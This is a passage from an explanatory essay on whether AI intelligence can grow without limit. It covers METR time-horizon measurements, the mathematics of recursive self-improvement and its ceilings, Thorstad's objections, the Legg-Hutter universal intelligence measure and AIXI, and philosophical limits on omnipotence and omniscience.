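Outside games, winning odds are an even worse guide to how much better one model is than another. If one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, the odds are about a thousand to one, but the winner need not be a thousand times better at coding. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses similar mathematics, and Lewis objects that the intervals between its scores come from the S-shaped curve its designers assumed. He makes a similar objection to measures of prediction error, such as a language model's loss. He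 compares them to human reaction times, which can be measured exactly even though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

### Time horizons

Talk of exponential progress in AI most often relies on a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Researchers at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, it was around 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

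The hours measure how long the task takes a person, and the AI may need much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. METR also leaves out the earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that most real work depends on, so that the test is fair to both people and machines.

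The doubling time for horizons on METR's chart has since fallen from seven months to about four, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is eightfold growth a year, up from a little over threefold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

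Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because tests were running out of tasks hard enough for the models. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* described an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. METR has since added longer tasks and some that need judgement and are hard to score. Models are improving on the judgement tasks but remain weaker at them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

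The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. This would not affect the doubling time, because every horizon would be multiplied by the same number.

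Equal ratios may still not represent equal progress. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

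Lewis asks what would follow if hours were a linear scale of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. On a linear scale, that one product update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that the example is a little unfair, because the estimates are noisy and the increase is much smaller at 80% reliability. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than it had gained before, so someone who believes that capability did more than double can accept the result, though few people who use these models would.

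Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons may come from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes rises much faster than the difficulty. A mathematics student might answer in an hour an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but he doubts that the student has hundreds of times his ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's code. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in an AI's ability will produce exponential growth in its time horizon. Lewis accepts that the data are also consistent with the opposite reading, in which time is the true scale and intuitions about ability are roughly logarithmic.

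Time horizons might instead be a scale of usefulness, since employers pay for work by the hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) extrapolated horizons at 80% reliability from capability scores and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation adds error, but these gaps are far larger than the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points in a similar direction, since the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

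Lewis thinks the measures still have some value despite these problems. People can often rank the gaps between scores as well as the scores themselves. His example is that the United States and North Korea are much further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. Temperature also began as a vague idea of more and less. Early thermometers used liquids that expanded in slightly different ways, until physicists found a scale that did not depend on the liquid. AI researchers may find a similar scale for intelligence, but they haven't yet.

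### Infinity on one scale and 100% on another

Even a genuine ratio scale can mislead when its numbers become very large. Ord's example concerns reliability. Suppose a system succeeds at each task with probability $p$, independently of the others. The mean number of tasks up to a failure is

$$M = \frac{1}{1 - p}.$$

At 99% reliability, $M$ is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. At 100% the system never fails, and $M$ is infinite. A gain of one percentage point in reliability has therefore taken $M$ from 100 to infinity. The infinite value means only that the system has completely mastered one kind of task, which could be as narrow as adding up receipts.

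In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, and Ord uses a distinction from physics to separate real singularities from apparent ones. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, the equations went to infinity at the black hole's edge, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from the choice of coordinates and disappeared in others. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity because it remains in any coordinates. An infinite mean time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because on the percentage scale the system just reaches 100%.

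Ord thinks an infinite time horizon would be much the same. An AI that had one could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long the task. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, only more slowly, so the choice between Elo ratings and winning odds would not matter here. But any endless scale can be converted into a finite one, for instance by replacing $M$ with $1 - 1/M$, which is the reliability $p$ again. Arithmetic alone therefore cannot show that an infinity in a measure of intelligence is essential. Showing that would require a reason to think the scale measures something that could exist in unlimited amounts.

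### The self-improvement argument

The best-known reason to expect intelligence to rise without end comes from Good's 1965 paper. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which would be a still better designer, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

An endless series of improvements can have a limited total. If the first machine adds one unit of intelligence, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never exceeds two units. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

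Modellers often express that claim with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where $A$ is the AI's capability, $t$ is time, $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ describes how much being more capable helps with becoming more capable. If $r = 0$, capability doesn't help at all and $A$ grows in a straight line. If $r = 1$, twice the capability means twice the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. An exponential curve gets very high but is finite at every moment.

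If $r$ is greater than 1, $A$ reaches infinity in a finite time. Take $r = 2$ and $k = 1$, with $A$ starting at 1. The solution is

$$A = \frac{1}{1 - t}.$$

Capability is 2 at $t = 0.5$, 10 at $t = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $t = 0.999$. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit in before $t = 1$. With a lower $r$ of 1.1 and the same starting point, capability still becomes infinite, but later, at $t = 10$.

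This is also the curve for Ord's example of reliability. If $A$ is the mean number of tasks between failures, the success rate is $1 - 1/A$, which here equals $t$. The success rate could therefore rise in a straight line from zero to 100% while $A$ grows without limit. A formula like this is informative only if $A$ measures something definite, and Lewis's argument suggests that general capability does not yet have a scale for measuring $r$.

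Economists avoid this problem by letting $A$ stand for efficiency, or how much research work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Ord describes a version based on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1 - \beta}.$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour is computing power times efficiency, $L = CA$. With fixed computing power, the equation takes the earlier form with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.3 and the model goes to infinity. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord stresses that the amount of labour explodes in this model, and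 that the intelligence of each AI researcher need not change.

### Why the time per cycle matters

Ord found that the usual equation hides a possibility. Whenever $r$ is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and also reaches infinity, so the two seem to go together. They don't have to. If

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A,$$

the solution is $A = A_0^{\,e^t}$, where $A_0$ is the starting value. Starting from 10, capability is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than $10^{20}$ after three. This overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite at every moment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred an equation of this type because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

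The equations above also treat improvement as continuous, but developers work in rounds, designing a system, training it, and then using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, such as a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the period, no matter how fast the improvements grow.

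Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing research that doubles the speed of computers, and so their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and after four years they have finished infinitely many. If the doublings instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and capability would not reach infinity in a finite time.

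Ord proves that reaching infinity in finite time has exactly two requirements: the generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are large enough, provided the generations speed up fast enough. Without that speedup, even enormous and growing gains are not enough.

He considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would soon run out of such improvements. Designing a better pretraining run takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) reports simulations in which even an agent that always chose the most promising idea needed about 95 times as long when each experiment took 100 times as long.

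### Ceilings and the S-shaped curve

Capability may also run into a ceiling, a level that it cannot pass. Ord lists several, any of which could stop self-improvement first:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could lose a game that it started from a bad enough position.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow.
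- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program that could run on the same computer.
- Training data leaves out a lot of what people know, especially what they find hard to put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have flaws that stop progress well before any of these limits.

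A ceiling turns exponential growth into an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. The simplest equation for it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the height of the ceiling. When $A$ is 1% of $K$, it is still growing at 99% of the exponential rate. At half of $K$ the rate has fallen to 50%, and near $K$ growth almost stops. If capability starts at 1 and the ceiling is at a million, it can grow ten-thousandfold before the slowdown reaches even 1%. Early data can therefore fit an exponential almost perfectly and reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

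Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens the time between generations. Once that time could not get much shorter, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential and finally level off below a ceiling. He warns against assuming that this ceiling must be the limit of intelligence itself and then treating the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational, since an explosion could end far below that limit.

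People who build these models do not usually believe that the infinity would occur, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. They treat it as physicists often treat a singularity, as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that point. Such a model may still be the best description of the years before then.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He doubts that its intelligence would grow fast for long enough. In a model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a 1960 paper which predicted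 that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad gives four more reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by spending far more on research, because research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too. Jones's model already includes it as $\beta$, and the dispute is over whether $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh the extra labour.

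Another objection is that bottlenecks limit progress. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Physical constraints, such as energy and the size of atoms, are a further obstacle.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating. This is the weakest of his arguments, because Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. He invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and they could now offer time horizons. But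 Lewis's doubts apply equally to that answer and to Thorstad's objection.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that any gain in intelligence brings an equal proportional gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and whose work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Ord's mathematics supports him, because growth over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out a later explosion.

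Some defenders of the hypothesis have retreated to a weaker version. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak form is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are weaker against this version because it does not require growth to continue through many orders of magnitude.

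In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided some direct evidence about bottlenecks by examining how much AI is speeding up the company's research. News reports of the study gave a possible twofold speedup. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the twofold speed-up a strong reason to expect AI to take over AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires more capable AI to provide more research labour, that labour to produce more research even if computing power stays the same, and that research to produce more capable AI. Davidson concludes that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks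 a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a twofold speed-up shows only that the part AI cannot accelerate is less than half of the work. If that part is a third, research can never go more than three times as fast.

Finite growth can still be very fast. A capability that doubled every month, with the doubling time staying constant, would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress, and safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

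## The mathematical definition of a most intelligent agent

One formal theory treats intelligence as a single number with a known maximum. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula for scoring agents. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence on a continuum based on this score. Legg and Hutter both now work at Google DeepMind.

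In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent can judge from the reward how well it is doing, so it doesn't need the goal described in words. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A good agent notices if the coins are biased and changes its guess.

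### The universal intelligence score

The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
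- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards the same preference for simplicity.

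Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist that earned 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and nothing in the third would score 0.325. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.03. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue very low, below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the basic program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

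The score cannot exceed 1. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a coin, a particular program of $K$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-K}$. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can produce at most one program, and the probabilities add up to at most 1. Since the reward in each environment is also at most 1, so is the weighted sum.

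No agent reaches 1, because one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does, and every agent loses that environment's share of the total. Leike and Hutter (2015) call this environment "hell" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. An agent that scored 0.6 could never have a successor twice as intelligent on this scale, because the successor would have to score 1.2. Stretching the scale to remove its upper limit would not change the order of the agents, so the same agent would still come first.

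The theory provides much less information about how people would score. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but they could not tell how well a person would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They thought people might not score especially high compared with some learning programs. We therefore cannot tell from the maximum score alone how far it is above human ability.

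### How AIXI would work

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives each one the weight $2^{-K}$. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses from the environment, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

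The coin game shows the first two steps. Suppose only two hypotheses are left: that the coins are fair, and that both always land heads. If the program for the second is three bits longer, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of fair coins. Guessing one head then has an expected reward of $\frac{8}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.44$, and guessing two heads has $\frac{8}{9} \times \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.33$, so AIXI guesses one. If both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Guessing two heads is now worth 0.5 and guessing one is worth 0.33, so AIXI switches to guessing two.

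Planning matters when actions have delayed effects. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at every step. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down brings sixteen times what resting would have brought in that step. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while AIXI climbs. Planning also makes AIXI explore without a separate instruction. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action likely to reveal something useful has a higher expected reward in the long run, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

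AIXI gets the highest score almost by definition. The score is an agent's expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights, and AIXI is the agent that maximises it. Legg and Hutter derived the score from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

"Optimal" here means best on the weighted average, so an optimal agent can still do badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

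### The diagonal example

For any agent that a computer can run, one can construct an environment that defeats it completely. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the construction for programs that predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. The environment runs a copy of the predictor to find its next prediction, then outputs the opposite.

One simple predictor always names whichever digit has been more common so far, and names 0 if there is a tie. It begins with 0, so the environment outputs 1. Now 1 is more common and the predictor names it, so the environment outputs 0. The count is tied again, so the cycle repeats forever and produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, although the pattern is easy to continue.

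A better predictor would recognise the alternation, but the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats it too. Adding randomness helps only a little, because the environment can calculate which digit the predictor is less likely to predict and output that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. If the environment rewards correct predictions, another agent built for that one sequence gets every reward. So no computable agent is best in every environment.

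The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as showing that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. AIXI escapes the construction only because no environment in $E$ can run a copy of it.

Failing to learn one sequence may barely lower a good predictor's universal score. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence with a description of up to $n$ bits must be at least about $n$ bits long, and that some such programs are not much longer than this. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a description of up to 1,000 bits, any sequence it cannot learn needs more than 1,000 bits, so that sequence's weight in the score is below $2^{-1000}$. Legg's result rules out a short, elegant program that can predict everything, but it allows a series of ever longer programs, each able to learn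 more than the last.

Leike and Hutter similarly prove that no computable agent reaches AIXI's overall score, which is the maximum, but that some computable agent comes as close to it as anyone likes. For every computable agent, there is therefore another with a higher score. Their proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first $k$ steps, with $k$ large enough that later rewards hardly matter. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build such agents, because nobody could work out the table's entries. The table would also be very large. With ten possible responses at each step, it would need about $10^{20}$ rows to cover 20 steps.

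### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert, seem to rule out general intelligence. They show that every method does equally well on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits. Two of them begin with 1, 1, and one of these continues with 1 and the other with 0. If all eight are equally likely, every prediction of the third digit is right half the time. The same holds for longer sequences, so even after a million 1s in a row, another 1 would be no more likely than a 0.

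Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their score because they do not weight all environments equally. The reply is good, and it shows why the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Nobody could learn anything in a world where a million 1s gave no reason to expect another, but people do not live in such a world. Legg and Hutter accept that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none.

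The theorems do show that any method of learning needs assumptions about the world, and someone has to justify those assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends a version of Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The paper proves that a rival can outdo this version only to the extent that the rival has information about the data built in. The result still depends on a starting point, which the paper calls an "information vantage point".

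### Approximating something that cannot run

The most obvious objection to AIXI is that no computer can run it. Calculating $K$ exactly would require knowing which programs eventually finish, and no program can determine that in general. The score has the same problem. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every regularity, so they test real sequences for as many as they can. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a similar practical test for agents in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

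Some programs approximate AIXI, and they improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for linear gains in intelligence. They see a possible link to language models, because pretraining also rewards good prediction and therefore good compression. On this view, pretraining is a limited approximation to the universal method.

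Sterkenburg doubts that this explains much. For any learning program that a computer can run, someone could choose the details of the ideal so that the program counts as an approximation to it. Every approximation also loses what made the ideal attractive, the ability to learn all computable patterns. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions a program relies on and where they hold. His objection doesn't change AIXI's status as the most intelligent agent by this definition, but it weakens the idea that today's models are visibly approaching AIXI.

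### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more strictly on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. If that program is $c$ bits long, changing machines alters $K$ by at most about $c$ bits and each weight by a factor of at most about $2^c$. For a 100-bit translation program, that limit is about $10^{30}$.

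The choice of machine matters less for prediction in the long run, since a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that it can make the ranking almost arbitrary.

Their main example works like a superstition. It takes any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and a reference machine with a very short program for an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again after any other action. An AIXI based on this machine might start out 99% sure that it is in that environment, so acting could earn at most about 0.01 in expectation. If doing nothing is worth 0.05, AIXI does nothing. It never finds out that acting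 is safe, because the normal environment and the punishing one look exactly the same as long as it does nothing.

A predictor does not get stuck this way because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that correctly predicts only a third of the digits in a sequence, which is worse than guessing at random, because it assigns a high probability to being punished for any change in its behaviour. Some AIXIs score close to the minimum when their intelligence is measured using a different universal Turing machine. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI for some choice of machine.

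Dominance, a ranking that holds whatever the weights, does not help either. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for each agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. An AI can dominate people on a list of tasks that people care about, but once the list includes every computable task, the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

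Excluding these machines as contrived requires a definition of a natural machine, even though nobody would choose a computer with a special short program for punishing action. The best-known attempt at a definition failed. Markus Müller proposed weighting machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, but an agent that explores enough to escape every superstition will also take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

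Some comparisons are still meaningful despite this result. Legg and Hutter found that their ranking of simple agents changed little across natural choices of machine. But "the most intelligent possible agent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes the choice explicit by defining AIXI as the best agent for a given set of starting probabilities.

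### Worlds that contain other AIXIs

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. They therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI or AIXI's own workings. In such a world, AIXI's predictions are not guaranteed to become accurate.

Extending the list is harder than it looks because adding one strategy may make it necessary to add another. Suppose two agents are trying to predict each other, and the second agent's list doesn't include the first agent's strategy. Adding it changes what the second agent expects and may change its best strategy. The first agent's list may not include that new strategy, and adding it may change the first agent's strategy again. A solution needs a list that already includes the best strategies for agents who use that list.

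*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a list. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions and observations. Earlier researchers had let AIXI-like agents reason about one another by using an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The paper extends this idea and also proves that there is an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about agents who use the same predictor. Its agents can then form consistent predictions of one another.

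These agents may also act differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. An agent in the new theory treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it compares 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

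Meulemans and colleagues chose this decision theory partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what tends to occur together. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, the best choice would be to defect. The extension fills a gap in the theory, but it requires choosing a decision theory as well as the weights. No computer could run the resulting agent, because Putnam's argument applies to any predictor that learns every computable pattern.

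The best formal account of intelligence thus does not support the idea of unlimited capability. It describes a maximum that no machine could reach and that depends on how someone weights the environments. Even an agent at that maximum would get no reward in hell and would be shot in the thirteenth round of the game with the $10 notes.

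## Limits set by logic, computation and physics

Philosophers of religion have long tried to define unlimited power (omnipotence) and unlimited knowledge (omniscience). The obvious definition of omnipotence, the ability to do anything, leads to an old puzzle. Could an omnipotent being create a stone too heavy for it to lift? There is something it cannot do either way, since it cannot lift the stone if the answer is yes and cannot create it if the answer is no.

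René Descartes held that logic does not bind God. Harry Frankfurt concluded from this in 1964 that a being that can do the impossible could create a stone it cannot lift and then lift it. This resolves the puzzle, but if contradictions can be true, nobody can draw any conclusion about what such a being could or could not do.

Most philosophers keep the laws of logic and look for a better definition of omnipotence. George Mavrodes argued in 1963 that if God is omnipotent, "a stone that God cannot lift" is a contradiction in terms, so failing to create one is no more a weakness than failing to draw a square circle. C. Wade Savage objected in "The Paradox of the Stone" (1967) that this begs the question, because the puzzle is supposed to show that nothing could be omnipotent and Mavrodes starts by assuming that God is.

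Savage's own answer separates the two powers. Suppose one being can create stones of any weight and another can lift stones of any weight. The first cannot create a stone that the second cannot lift, but this does not limit the weight of the stones it can create. The same holds if one being has both powers. "God cannot create a stone that God cannot lift" then means only that God can lift every stone God can create.

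### Everything that is logically possible

Thomas Aquinas limited omnipotence to what is logically possible, which excludes making a spherical cube, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*. But making something that its maker cannot lift is logically possible, since boatbuilders regularly build boats they cannot lift. On Savage's account, an omnipotent being could never do this, so it could not do everything that is logically possible.

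One revised definition of omnipotence requires only that a being can do whatever is logically possible *for that being*. This definition is too broad. Philosophers imagine a man, usually named McEar, who by his nature can do nothing except scratch his ear. He would count as omnipotent because he can do everything that is possible for him. Free choice causes a different problem. It is possible that Smith freely chooses tea, but on some views of free will nobody else, however powerful, could bring that about.

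The encyclopedia entry therefore treats omnipotence as maximal power, or as much power as anything could have. Even under this definition, two omnipotent agents could not exist together, according to an older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, at least one would fail.

### Whether anyone could know everything

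In 1984 the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths, and so no complete set of truths for an omniscient being to know. His argument uses Georg Cantor's 1891 theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets. Suppose there were a set $T$ of all truths, and choose one truth $t$ from it. For every subset of $T$, it is either true that $t$ belongs to that subset or true that it doesn't. Each subset therefore gives a different truth, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of $T$. But by Cantor's theorem $T$ has more subsets than members, so it must leave out some truths, which contradicts the assumption that it contains them all.

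Cantor's theorem also applies to infinite sets. If each truth is paired with a different subset of the truths, at least one subset is always left over. One such subset contains every truth that does not belong to the subset it is paired with. If this subset were paired with some truth, that truth would belong to it exactly if it did not, which is a contradiction.

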